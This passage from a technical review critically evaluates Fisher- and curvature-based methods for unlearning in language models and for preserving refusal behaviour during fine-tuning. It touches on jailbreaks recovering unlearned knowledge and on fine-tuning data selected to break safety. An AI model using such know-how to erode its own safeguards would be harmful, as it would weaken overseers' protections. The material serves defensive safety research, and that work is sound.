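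Dampening worked well on rockets and changed only 1.7% of the weights. On sea images, it removed too much. The retrained model still classified most of them correctly because it had learned the broader class from other scenes, so some of the dampened weights probably supported that general knowledge. With a vision transformer, dampening removed too little, and the attack identified 82.2% of sea images as training data, compared with 66.0% for the retrained model. The random images are a weak test of forgetting because the original model already behaved almost like the retrained one on them.

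The results also depend heavily on how a method uses the scores. An earlier method, Fisher Forgetting, adds noise to every weight in proportion to its relative importance for the forget set. When Foster and colleagues used it to remove a class of vehicles, accuracy on the remaining images fell to 5.8%, compared with 83.0% after dampening. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, a later variant of dampening, replaces the Fisher score with the gradient of the norm of the model's output, which can be computed without labels.

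### FILA: choosing where LoRA training starts

On language models, researchers more often combine Fisher scores with further training. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use them to choose the starting point of a LoRA addition. Ordinary LoRA starts with $BA=0$. Their method, FILA, instead moves part of the original matrix into the trainable addition:

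$$W=(W-BA)+BA$$

It then freezes $W-BA$ and trains $B$ and $A$. The model's outputs are the same before training starts, but the part that training can change now contains weights with high forget-to-retain ratios. Ideally, FILA would choose $B$ and $A$ to minimize

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(R_{ij}\,(W-BA)_{ij}\right)^2,\qquad R_{ij}=\frac{F^{f}_{ij}}{F^{r}_{ij}}$$

so that $BA$ copies the high-ratio weights most accurately. The scores are empirical Fisher scores, with the label problem that this involves.

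This minimization has no closed-form solution, so Cha and colleagues give every weight in a row the same importance, $\sqrt{\sum_j R_{ij}}$, which allows a standard matrix decomposition to solve the problem. This simplification discards most of the information about individual weights and lets one inaccurate ratio affect a whole row. If 4,096 weights each have a ratio of 1, the row's importance is 64. If noise in a tiny retain score raises one of those ratios to 10,000, the row's importance rises to about 119.

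FILA also allows changes to low-ratio weights, because it only sets the initial values of $B$ and $A$, and training them can change weights anywhere in the matrix.

Cha and colleagues tested FILA with two loss functions. Gradient difference (GD) raises the prediction loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. GD can be unstable because the forget-set loss can grow without limit. Their own inverted hinge loss (IHL) replaces the forget-set part with the probability of the true next token, minus that of the most likely alternative, plus 1. This term always stays between 0 and 2.

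GPT-Neo models were trained to forget 32 passages of 200 tokens each. Unlearning counted as successful once the model reproduced the passages less well than text it had never seen. The table gives averages for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

| Loss | Starting point | Passes through the data | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 52.3 | 10.4 |
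| GD | Ordinary LoRA | 14.0 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| GD | FILA | 6.8 | 44.8 | 68.7 |
| IHL | Ordinary LoRA | 17.8 | 49.6 | 22.2 |
| IHL | FILA | 10.3 | 49.6 | 16.0 |

FILA made unlearning faster with both losses, but it protected general ability only with IHL. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding FILA to GD raised perplexity from 31.8 to 54.5. Cha and colleagues attribute this to FILA speeding up training in whatever direction the loss pushes, including GD's tendency to diverge. That is plausible, but the rise in perplexity also suggests that the trainable part contained much more than the memorized passages. Changing weights that served only those passages should do little harm to the model's performance on other text, however fast the training.

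The comparison with ordinary LoRA also doesn't show how much the Fisher ratio contributes. FILA starts from large components of the original matrix, and this alone might speed up training. PiSSA, the earlier method that inspired FILA, starts from large components without Fisher weighting, so it would be a useful control.

### VILA: variance and cost

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, criticize FILA's scores and its cost. They point out that an average squared gradient is not a variance unless the average gradient is zero:

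$$\mathbb{E}[g^2]=\mathrm{Var}(g)+\left(\mathbb{E}[g]\right)^2$$

The average gradient is unlikely to be zero on a forget set, which differs from the training data as a whole. The VILA method therefore subtracts the squared average and takes the ratio of two variances.

The identity is correct, but it doesn't imply that the variance is a better measure of importance, because subtracting the average from dataset gradients is not equivalent to drawing labels from the model. In the one-weight refusal model, if every label in the dataset is a refusal, every slope is the same and the variance is 0. The uncorrected empirical score was already far too low, so the correction moves the estimate further from the true value.

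One criticism of FILA is that it takes a lot of compute, because it needs gradients for every weight in the model. Kim and colleagues measured its running time on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. With Llama-2-7B and 10% of the authors, FILA took 9.22 GPU hours, nearly all of it for setup, compared with 2.08 for retraining and 0.36 for VILA. But retraining here means repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forgotten authors. Repeating Llama's pretraining would take vastly more compute, so FILA could still be worthwhile for removing pretraining data.

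VILA saves time by computing gradients only for $B$ and $A$, which it initializes at random. It multiplies their variances to estimate a score for every weight in $W$. The estimate can't isolate individual weights. If the forget set affects only the weights at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2, the product also gives high scores to the weights at row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1.

Despite these objections, Kim and colleagues report strong results for VILA. With GD on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, ordinary LoRA reduced accuracy on biology questions from 64% to 55%, FILA to 61% and VILA to 37%. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions stayed at 43% to 44% with all three. Kim and colleagues also tested negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, on a benchmark built from books. Verbatim recall scores were 14.3 with ordinary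 LoRA, 85.0 with FILA and 2.8 with VILA. Each model had to keep at least 95% of its original general ability.

### Do the gains hold up in another group's tests?

In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue that Fisher selection has a problem beyond inaccurate scores. They hypothesize that a single weight often contributes to many concepts because of superposition. If so, few weights matter only for the forget set, and a more accurate score would not find many more.

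Their method, ReGLU, compares layer outputs instead of scoring weights. It records them on the forget set and the retain set, computes a covariance matrix for each, and forms

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{Cov}_f-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_r$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the retain set counts. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in which outputs vary a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set. ReGLU starts LoRA in those directions. During training, it also penalizes changes that point along the main directions of the retain set's outputs.

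Xiao and colleagues reran FILA and VILA on TOFU, so their results can be compared with those of Kim and colleagues. Both groups measured forget quality, the logarithm of a p-value. The p-value comes from a test that compares the unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors with those of a reference model that was never trained on data about them. A value near zero means the test can't distinguish the two models. The table gives averages over the three forget-set sizes for Llama-2-7B.

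| Loss | Starting point | VILA paper (2025) | ReGLU paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | -12.7 | -11.3 |
| IHL | Ordinary LoRA | -7.8 | -11.3 |
| IHL | FILA | -1.6 | -6.9 |
| IHL | VILA | -0.6 | -7.2 |
| IHL | ReGLU | – | -2.4 |
| GD | Ordinary LoRA | -9.9 | -10.1 |
| GD | FILA | -11.0 | -9.7 |
| GD | VILA | -1.6 | -10.3 |
| GD | ReGLU | – | -8.9 |

FILA clearly helped with IHL in both papers. With GD, it made forget quality slightly worse in one paper and slightly better in the other. VILA's large advantage over FILA disappeared in the rerun. Each group searched for its own training settings, which could explain much of the disagreement. But a benefit that depends this much on tuning is weak evidence that VILA's scores identify the right weights.

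The averages can also mislead, because the p-value depends on the number of questions. If $D$ is the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions and $n$ is the number of questions, a standard approximation gives

$$\log_{10}p\approx0.30-0.43\,nD^2$$

A gap of 0.3 gives a score of about -1.3 with the 40 questions of the 1% task, -7.5 with 200 questions and -15.3 with 400, so the larger tasks dominate the averages. Converting scores back to gaps gives a fairer comparison, but the two groups' results still differ. For GD with VILA on the 10% task, Kim and colleagues' score of -1.18 implies a gap of about 0.09, while Xiao and colleagues' -14.7 implies 0.29. The original model in the later paper had a gap of about 0.31, so VILA barely reduced the gap in that test.

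ReGLU had the best average with each loss in Xiao and colleagues' tests, but this doesn't confirm the superposition argument, because ReGLU also adds a penalty during training that FILA and VILA lack. On WMDP, lower accuracy on hazardous questions is better. With GD, ReGLU's starting point alone gave 39.9%, slightly worse than VILA's 38.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 35.1%. With IHL, the starting point alone gave 44.0%, better than FILA's 48.8% and VILA's 51.0%, and both Fisher methods did worse than ordinary LoRA's 47.2%. Comparing layer outputs therefore looks promising, but its advantage over Fisher scores depends on the loss.

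### Comparing selection rules

None of those comparisons includes a random choice of weights, which would help separate the benefit of a good map from the benefit of the training procedure. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, do include one, although they don't test Fisher scores. WAGLE scores a weight $\theta_i$ from its gradients on the forget loss and the retain loss:

$$S_i=\theta_i\,g^{f}_i-\frac1\gamma\,g^{r}_i\,g^{f}_i$$

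The first term is a SNIP score without the absolute value. The second adjusts for the effect on the retain set, using $\gamma$ in place of the curvature of the retain loss. WAGLE trains the weights with the largest absolute scores and freezes the rest.

The table shows results for forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors with Llama-2-7B-chat. Each score averages several measures, and higher is better. The forgetting scores are not comparable with the forget quality figures above.

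| Weights trained | GD: forgetting | GD: general ability | NPO: forgetting | NPO: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| Random mask | 0.495 | 0.809 | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| Largest weights | 0.249 | 0.902 | 0.267 | 0.896 |
| Top Wanda scores | 0.275 | 0.882 | 0.329 | 0.863 |
| LoRA | 0.317 | 0.866 | 0.940 | 0.680 |
| WAGLE mask | 0.535 | 0.813 | 0.960 | 0.619 |

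Random masks produced nearly as much forgetting as WAGLE's. With NPO, the model lost much more general ability under random masks, so the choice of weights mainly affected how much general ability the model kept. Masks based on weight size or Wanda scores preserved general ability largely because the model hardly forgot anything compared with the original model, whose forgetting score was 0.245.

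WAGLE's best masks typically include 80% to 95% of all weights. Two random masks that each contain 90% of the weights have an expected IoU of 0.82, which helps explain why a random mask can do nearly as well. WAGLE's mask may be useful for identifying the 5% to 20% of weights to freeze, but it is only very weak evidence that information about the forgotten authors is stored in a small region of the weights.

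Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use scores to scale a change instead of choosing a mask. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and records how every weight changes. Subtracting that change from the model trained on all the data should remove what the forget set taught it, but it can remove other knowledge as well. Cai and colleagues multiply each weight's change by

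$$\frac{|g^{f}_i|^\tau}{|g^{f}_i|^\tau+|g^{r}_i|^\tau}$$

before subtracting it. They call the version with $\tau=1$ the gradient version and the one with $\tau=2$ the Fisher version. If the forget gradient is 3 and the retain gradient is 1, the gradient version keeps 75% of the change and the Fisher version keeps 90%.

The Fisher version squares the dataset's average gradient, whereas an empirical Fisher score averages the squared gradients of individual examples. The squared average, $(\mathbb{E}[g])^2$, is the part of the average squared gradient that VILA subtracts. Both papers report better unlearning from what they present as Fisher information, even though they use complementary parts of the average squared gradient.

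Kim and colleagues' own tests gave similar results. With GD on the small language model Phi-1.5B, the average forget quality was -8.7 for FILA and -7.3 for VILA. A version that used only the absolute value of the average gradient did almost as well as VILA, at -7.4. With IHL, however, VILA was clearly better, scoring -1.3, while the average gradient scored -3.3 and FILA scored -3.1.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the gradient and Fisher versions both greatly improved on plain task arithmetic. Average forget quality rose from -6.2 to -0.7 with the gradient version and -0.9 with the Fisher version, while general ability rose from 0.495 to 0.556 and 0.562, respectively. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the gradient version again had better forget quality, and general ability was nearly identical. Squaring the gradients, as the Fisher version does,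 therefore gave no clear benefit. Multiplying every weight's change by the same well-chosen constant also worked reasonably well, though results were very sensitive to its value. Random multipliers gave highly variable results.

### Variation between runs and the return of forgotten knowledge

These studies provide little evidence about whether Fisher scores would select the same weights in a model trained from a different seed. Foster and colleagues report zero variation when forgetting rockets and sea images because dampening a given classifier is deterministic. A classifier trained from another seed could use different weights to recognize rockets. When they drew different random sets of images to forget, accuracy on the remaining images had a standard deviation of 3.4 points for dampened ResNet-18 models, compared with 0.1 for retrained ones. Cha and colleagues also found that the same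 training recipe could succeed on one set of memorized passages and fail on another.

A proper seed test would train several models on the same data with different random seeds, compute a Fisher mask for each, and apply every mask to every model. If each mask worked only on its own model, it might still identify weights that matter in that model, but the locations would not carry over to the others. Comparing masks computed from different data samples on one model would show how much of the variation between models' masks could be noise in the scores.

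The model may also still contain the forgotten knowledge and have only stopped producing it. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge by supplying related information in the prompt or by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Foster and colleagues' membership inference attack can't detect knowledge that would return after a little more training, because they run it on the dampened model without training it further.

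A relearning test can help show whether an unlearned model still contains information it was meant to forget. Researchers fine-tune the model on part of the forget set and check whether it also recovers the rest. They do the same with a reference model that never learned any of the forget set, because some answers might improve through practice with similar questions. If the unlearned model recovers the held-out facts much better, it probably still contained information about them. Overly aggressive unlearning can also leave traces. Cha and colleagues found that training sometimes continued past the point where the unlearned model best matched the reference model, after which the forgotten data became easier to detect.

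Even lasting removal would not show that the scores had found where the model stored the knowledge, because scores can help select which weights to train without locating what the model knows. Cai and colleagues compute their gradients on the original model, before it has learned anything about TOFU's fictitious authors. Using the fully trained model instead made a negligible difference. Gradients from a model that has never learned a fact can't show where another model stored it, although they may predict which weights later training will change.

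One control that takes little compute would be to shuffle the forget-to-retain ratios among the weights of each matrix, then repeat the unlearning with the same loss and the same amount of tuning. Shuffling keeps the distribution of scores but removes the information about which weight has which score. If the shuffled scores worked equally well, the gain would come from the unlearning procedure rather than from which weights the original scores picked out.

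## Using Fisher scores to protect safety during fine-tuning

Developers who fine-tune an aligned model want it to learn a new task while still refusing harmful requests. Some methods freeze selected weights, including weights chosen by a score called Expected Safety Impact, which is not a Fisher score. Fisher-based methods usually restrict weight changes less strictly than freezing, using a penalty or a projection.

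The penalty works like EWC, charging each change according to its Fisher score on safety data. The projection collects the leading eigenvectors of the safety Fisher matrix as the columns of a matrix $V$. These directions span what researchers call a safety subspace. At every training step, the projection removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in that subspace:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g$$

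Suppose the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of 9 in one direction and 1 in another, and the new task pulls on both with a slope of 1. Under a penalty of strength $\lambda$, training minimizes

$$-\Delta_1-\Delta_2+\frac\lambda2\left(9\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2\right)$$

and settles at $\Delta_1=1/(9\lambda)$ and $\Delta_2=1/\lambda$. The sensitive direction moves a ninth as far as the other, but the penalty limits both. A projection that protects only the sensitive direction sets $\Delta_1$ to zero and puts no limit on $\Delta_2$. A penalty can therefore preserve safety just by keeping the whole update small, which makes its success harder to interpret.

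### AlignGuard-LoRA

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, use a projection to decide which part of a LoRA update to penalize most carefully. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, has four steps:

1. Compute an empirical Fisher matrix $F$ for each layer that has a LoRA addition.
2. Keep the leading eigenvectors, enough to cover about 80% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and form the projection $P$ onto them.
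3. Split the update $\Delta W=BA$ into an "alignment-critical" part, $\Delta W_A=P\,\Delta W$, and a task part, $\Delta W_T=(I-P)\,\Delta W$.
4. Train on the new task with a penalty on each part and a further penalty on overlap between them.

The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_A\|F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\|^2+\lambda_T\|H^{1/2}\Delta W_T\|^2+\text{overlap terms}$$

where $H$ is a second weighting matrix, which can be the identity.

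It is unclear whether $F$ measures anything about safety. The main definition uses gradients of the new task's loss, so for a model learning to summarize, the leading directions would be those that matter most for summaries. An appendix instead describes gradients on "alignment-sensitive tokens". If the main definition is right, the penalty slows learning in the directions the new task needs most, and refusal might survive because the model learns less.

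Das and colleagues pushed the weights along each eigenvector and found that directions with larger eigenvalues tended to reduce refusal more. This supports the claim that refusal is sensitive to these directions, but it doesn't show that the directions are specific to refusal. The test measured only refusal, and pushing along a direction with a large eigenvalue may well disturb other abilities too. They also computed the eigenvectors from two separate batches of data and found an average cosine similarity above 0.95 in the middle and later layers and about 0.87 in the early ones, so sampling error was probably not the main problem.

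The main result comes from fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on summarization. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 91.3% of the unsafe prompts in DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe prompts that the team assembled. It refused 71.4% after ordinary LoRA training and 92.3% after AlignGuard-LoRA. The paper calls this a 50% reduction in drift, but it defines drift as the refusal rate before fine-tuning minus the rate after, and by that definition AlignGuard-LoRA left no drift.

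The ablations are also hard to interpret. Removing the Fisher penalty increased drift by about 17%, which could mean a relative increase or 17 percentage points. If the full method halves ordinary LoRA's 19.9-point loss to about 10 points, a relative increase would put drift without the penalty at about 11.7 points, and most of the protection would remain. An increase of 17 percentage points would mean that the Fisher penalty accounts for nearly all of the protection.

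The paper reports that removing one term of the overlap penalty raised drift by 11.4%, but according to the formula, that term cannot affect training. The term is the squared cosine of the angle between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$, which is always zero because the projection makes them orthogonal. Either the code differs from the formula or runs vary enough to produce differences of this size by chance. If runs vary that much, the 17% effect of the Fisher penalty is not clearly distinguishable from noise.

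Das and colleagues also compared weighted and unweighted penalties, but only on the task part of the update. Refusal drift was 13.2% with $H$ set to the identity, 9.1% with squared gradients and 7.4% with a Fisher diagonal, while scores on the GLUE language tasks rose slightly, from 85.1 to 86.3. The weighting may have helped by making training more stable, without locating anything to do with refusal. The method treats this part of the update as the one that doesn't affect safety, and the paper describes estimating this Fisher on tokens unrelated to alignment. Changing $H$ also changes the overall strength of the penalty unless $\lambda_T$ is retuned.

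### SafeAnchor

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo and colleagues use a projection to protect a model as it is fine-tuned on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming, with 5,000 examples each. They compute the empirical Fisher for each layer's LoRA parameters on the mixed set of 500 refusals and helpful answers described earlier. About eight eigenvectors per layer account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues. For an attention query matrix, these are eight directions in a space of 131,072 LoRA parameters.

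The full method also relaxes the projection in layers whose Fisher scores have a small total, and it penalizes the KL divergence between the model's outputs on the safety examples before and after each stage. After every task, it recomputes the subspace and merges it with the old one. It also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and, if refusal has fallen by more than 5%, retrains it on safety data for 200 steps.

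The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-chat after all three tasks, averaged over five seeds. The safety score combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias.

| Training method | Safety | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC with LoRA | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| LoRA with 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
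| Relaxed projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Relaxed projection and KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Full SafeAnchor without updating the subspace | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Strict projection alone accounts for 36 of the 41.6 points that SafeAnchor gains over ordinary LoRA. This is much stronger evidence that the chosen directions matter than the AlignGuard-LoRA ablations provide. Eight random directions would together contain about 0.006% of a typical gradient's squared length, so removing them would hardly change training.

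For the same reason, a random subspace would be too easy a control. A harder control would use the leading Fisher directions computed from ordinary text. If removing those preserved safety equally well, the benefit would come from avoiding high-curvature directions in general. Guo and colleagues did not run this comparison. They report that the eigenvalues for a random subset of training data were nearly flat, so those data may have no clear leading directions. The poor result for EWC also doesn't settle whether penalties or projections work better, because EWC normally protects earlier tasks and Guo and colleagues do not say that the baseline used the same safety data.

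Relaxing the projection lets some of the task gradient back into the safety subspace, yet the safety score rose from 79.6 to 82.4. If movement in that subspace damaged safety, the score should have fallen or stayed the same. One explanation is that the Fisher matrix gives the same sensitivity for movement in either direction along an eigenvector, so strict projection also blocks movement that would strengthen refusal.

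The sample-size test gives reassuring but indirect evidence that the Fisher estimate is reliable with few examples. The safety score was 83.1 with 100 examples, 84.6 with 250, 85.2 with 500 and 85.4 with 1,000, and even the smallest sample did better than any competing method. But the method also uses these examples for the KL penalty and the corrective training, which could make up for a badly estimated subspace. Repeating the test with projection alone, and measuring how much the subspaces from different samples overlap, would show how sample size affects the Fisher estimate itself.

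Two implementation details could weaken the protection. First, LoRA usually starts with $B=0$, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero. The first Fisher matrix then contains no information about $A$, so every protected direction lies in $B$. Second, SafeAnchor uses AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales each parameter's gradient separately. For example, a projected gradient of $(4,\,-3)$ is orthogonal to a safety direction of $(0.6,\,0.8)$. But Adam's first step depends only on the gradient's signs, so it moves the weights along $(-1,\,1)$, and about 14% of that step's length lies in the safety direction. Projecting the optimizer's final update instead of the gradient would fix the second problem.

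### How an orthogonal update can bend

Even a perfect projection can become outdated as the weights change. Springer and colleagues study what happens when fine-tuning starts out orthogonal to the safety subspace. They call their three assumptions the Alignment Instability Condition:

- A few directions account for nearly all of the safety Fisher matrix's curvature.
- The fine-tuning gradient initially has almost no component in those directions.
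- As the weights move, the gradient turns toward those directions at a rate of at least $\gamma$, measured with Fisher weighting.

They model training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously down the gradient instead of in steps. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

where $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. By assumption, the first term barely touches the safety subspace. The second term can enter it.

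Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-a-c\,ab$, and suppose refusal depends only on $b$, with a Fisher score of $s$. At $a=b=0$ the loss has no slope in $b$, so training begins by increasing $a$ alone. But once $a$ has reached $t$, the loss slopes downward in $b$ at a rate of $ct$, and $b$ grows to about $ct^2/2$. The predicted safety damage is

$$\frac12\,s\,b^2\approx\frac{s\,c^2t^4}{8}$$

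The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues offer this fourth-power law as an explanation for why refusal can seem stable and then collapse.

The general proof is weaker than this example. It assumes smooth functions and a starting model that matches the ideal distribution of safe responses, though an appendix replaces the second assumption with a weaker one. The larger problem is that the proof's lower bound on the damage is a term that grows as $t^4$ minus a remainder of order $t^3$, and the remainder is larger when $t$ is small. If every constant equals 1 and $t=0.1$, the fourth-power term is 0.0000125 and the remainder can be 0.001, so the bound is negative and does not guarantee any damage. The law holds in the two-weight example because $a$ has no effect on refusal. In a real model, any small initial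 overlap with the safety subspace would also cause damage that grows as $t^2$, which would appear earlier. Springer and colleagues did not fit the law to measured training curves.

The argument does establish that an orthogonal start offers no lasting guarantee. Its force against projection methods is more limited, because the fourth-power derivation holds the Fisher matrix fixed and lets the gradient turn. A projection applied at every step blocks exactly this movement: in the example, removing the slope in $b$ each time keeps $b$ at zero. What it cannot block is a change in the sensitive directions themselves. Springer and colleagues bound this rotation by

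$$\|P(\theta)-P(\theta^*)\|\le\frac{2L\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|}{\Lambda}$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the safety subspace, $L$ limits how fast the Fisher matrix changes with the weights, and $\Lambda$ is the gap between the smallest protected eigenvalue and the largest unprotected one. A subspace without a clear gap can rotate quickly.

In the SafeAnchor experiments, the average cosine similarity between the query matrices' safety directions before and after a task was 0.87 to 0.91, and 0.82 over the whole sequence, compared with about 0.006 for random subspaces. Merging each new subspace with the old one may account for some of that stability. Still, keeping the original subspace instead of updating it lowered safety by only 5.1 points, so in this setting an outdated Fisher map remained useful through three tasks, or about 2,800 training steps.

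### Predicting which datasets damage safety

Springer and colleagues also tested whether Fisher information can predict the damage. For each weight matrix, they computed gradients on 100 safe completions, used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and formed an empirical Fisher matrix $F$. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, compressed each weight change in the same way, and calculated an overlap score:

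$$\mathrm{OS}=(R\,\Delta)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the weight change and $R$ the random projection. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
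| Random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Random math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca instructions selected to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for harmful answers and bad advice than for the three benign datasets. However, the selected Alpaca instructions did not clearly stand out by overlap score, even though they made Llama far more harmful than random Alpaca instructions did. This comparison is the most informative because both sets contain 100 examples from the same source. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original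 Fisher matrix misses.

The score also quadruples when the update $\Delta$ doubles in size. Random projection inflates the squared dot product between a gradient and an update by about $\|g\|^2\|\Delta\|^2/4096$ on average. If the true cosine between them is 0.005, this noise is about ten times the signal, so the score mostly measures how far the weights moved. Averaging the exact squared dot products would avoid the noise, and dividing by $\|\Delta\|^2$ would remove the effect of the update's size.

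In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues (not the SafeAnchor team) measured how the Fisher matrix changes with training. They used 100 safety prompts with refusals as labels and 100 science questions with correct answers as labels. In the starting model, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured total for safety and 27% for science. After safety training and then fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in the final layer's feed-forward "down" matrix rose 11.2-fold for safety and 1.2-fold for science. The largest safety eigenvalue fell in the middle layers. A Fisher penalty computed before fine-tuning would therefore have given the final layer too little protection, at least by this measure.

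Label choice may explain part of the increase, and also part of the flattening after safety training. In the one-weight refusal model, a drop in refusal from 99% to 96.7% raises the empirical score 11.2-fold. The sharper curvature could therefore be a result of weaker refusal instead of its cause. Label choice alone doesn't easily explain why the middle layers changed in the opposite direction.

Guo and colleagues also found that harmless examples chosen at random broke safety about as much as those whose gradients conflicted strongly or only a little with safety. This fits the claim that initial orthogonality is not enough, but it also fits the simpler account that refusal is fragile and most sizable updates damage it.

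### Does safety have its own directions?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) challenges the idea of a separate safety subspace. It reports that in Llama and Qwen models, the main directions of helpful and harmful updates overlap, and directions that strengthen safe behavior also strengthen useful behavior. If so, a projection cannot protect safety without also restricting useful learning.

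Their subspaces come from the singular vectors of weight updates, which are the directions in which training moved the weights furthest. Fisher eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which a small movement changes the outputs most. These directions can differ greatly. Moving the weights by 10 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 gives a predicted divergence of 0.05, while moving them by 0.1 along a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 gives 0.5. The first movement would dominate the update's singular vectors, although the second has ten times the predicted divergence. A defender of Fisher subspaces can therefore reply that helpful and harmful updates may share their largest directions and still differ in directions where the weights move little but the outputs are sensitive.

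SafeAnchor's results only partly support that reply. Its projection preserved much of the model's safety, but strict projection lowered performance on the new tasks by 4.4 points. Removing eight directions per layer should barely affect performance if the new tasks don't particularly depend on them. The loss suggests that the new tasks and safety rely on some of the same sensitive directions. The comparison of eigenvalues in *When Safety Routing Breaks* can't show whether they do, because two Fisher matrices can have differently concentrated eigenvalues and still share their leading eigenvectors.

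### Localization or smaller updates

To show that Fisher weighting identifies useful locations, a study has to compare it with a method that doesn't distinguish between weights, most simply an equal penalty on changes to every weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues included this control in their original EWC experiments on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. The equal penalty protected the old task but kept the network from learning the new one well, while EWC managed both. This is good evidence for weighting in a small image classifier. Later tests are less clear. For example, the EWC comparison in *Fishers for Free?* describes its baseline inconsistently, and van de Ven's test compared Fisher versions with no penalty rather than an equal one.

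A penalty that treats all weights equally is a fair control only if researchers tune its strength separately. If the average Fisher score is 0.01, replacing every score with 1 at the same $\lambda$ makes the penalty about 100 times stronger on average, and the model might stay safe only because the penalty kept it from learning the new task.

Averaging weights during training is another control that requires no safety data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, keep an exponential moving average:

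$$\bar\theta_t=\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

With $\beta=0.99$, the starting weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps, so the averaged model stays closer to the original. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that this averaging preserved safety in Llama models while they learned from ordinary instructions. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and number of steps also cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. None of these changes requires knowing which weights matter for refusal.

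Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca instructions selected to break safety. Its harmfulness score rose from 1.11 to 3.70 with full fine-tuning, but only to 1.18 with LoRA, which restricts the form of the update. LoRA therefore gave almost complete protection in this case without any safety map. It protected Qwen much less, and Guo and colleagues report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that LoRA's protection weakens with more training data.

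The KL penalty in SafeAnchor would be an especially useful control on its own because it directly measures the change in outputs that a Fisher penalty approximates, and it remains accurate after large weight changes. Guo and colleagues tested it only in combination with the projection, where it added 1.3 points.

A fair test would run each method at several strengths, compare refusal at equal performance on the new task, and report how far the weights moved. If a Fisher penalty computed on refusal data preserved refusal better than both weight averaging and a penalty applied equally to all weights, its scores would contain useful information about which weights to restrict during training. If it also did better than a Fisher penalty computed on ordinary text, some of that information would be specific to safety.

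## Using K-FAC curvature to edit a model

Developers can also use curvature to decide how to edit a trained model. Merullo and colleagues delete low-curvature (flat) directions to stop a model from reciting its training data, while *CrispEdit* writes new facts along flat directions. Unlike a mask, these edits usually change every weight in a matrix, but only along directions chosen based on their K-FAC curvature.

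### Deleting the flat directions

For one weight matrix $W$, the deletion works as follows:

1. Run ordinary training text through the model, draw labels from its own predictions, and compute the K-FAC factors $A$ (inputs) and $S$ (output gradients).
2. Find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $S$, and rewrite the matrix in their coordinates, $C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$.
3. Sort the pairs by their curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and keep them from the top down until they account for a chosen share of the total.
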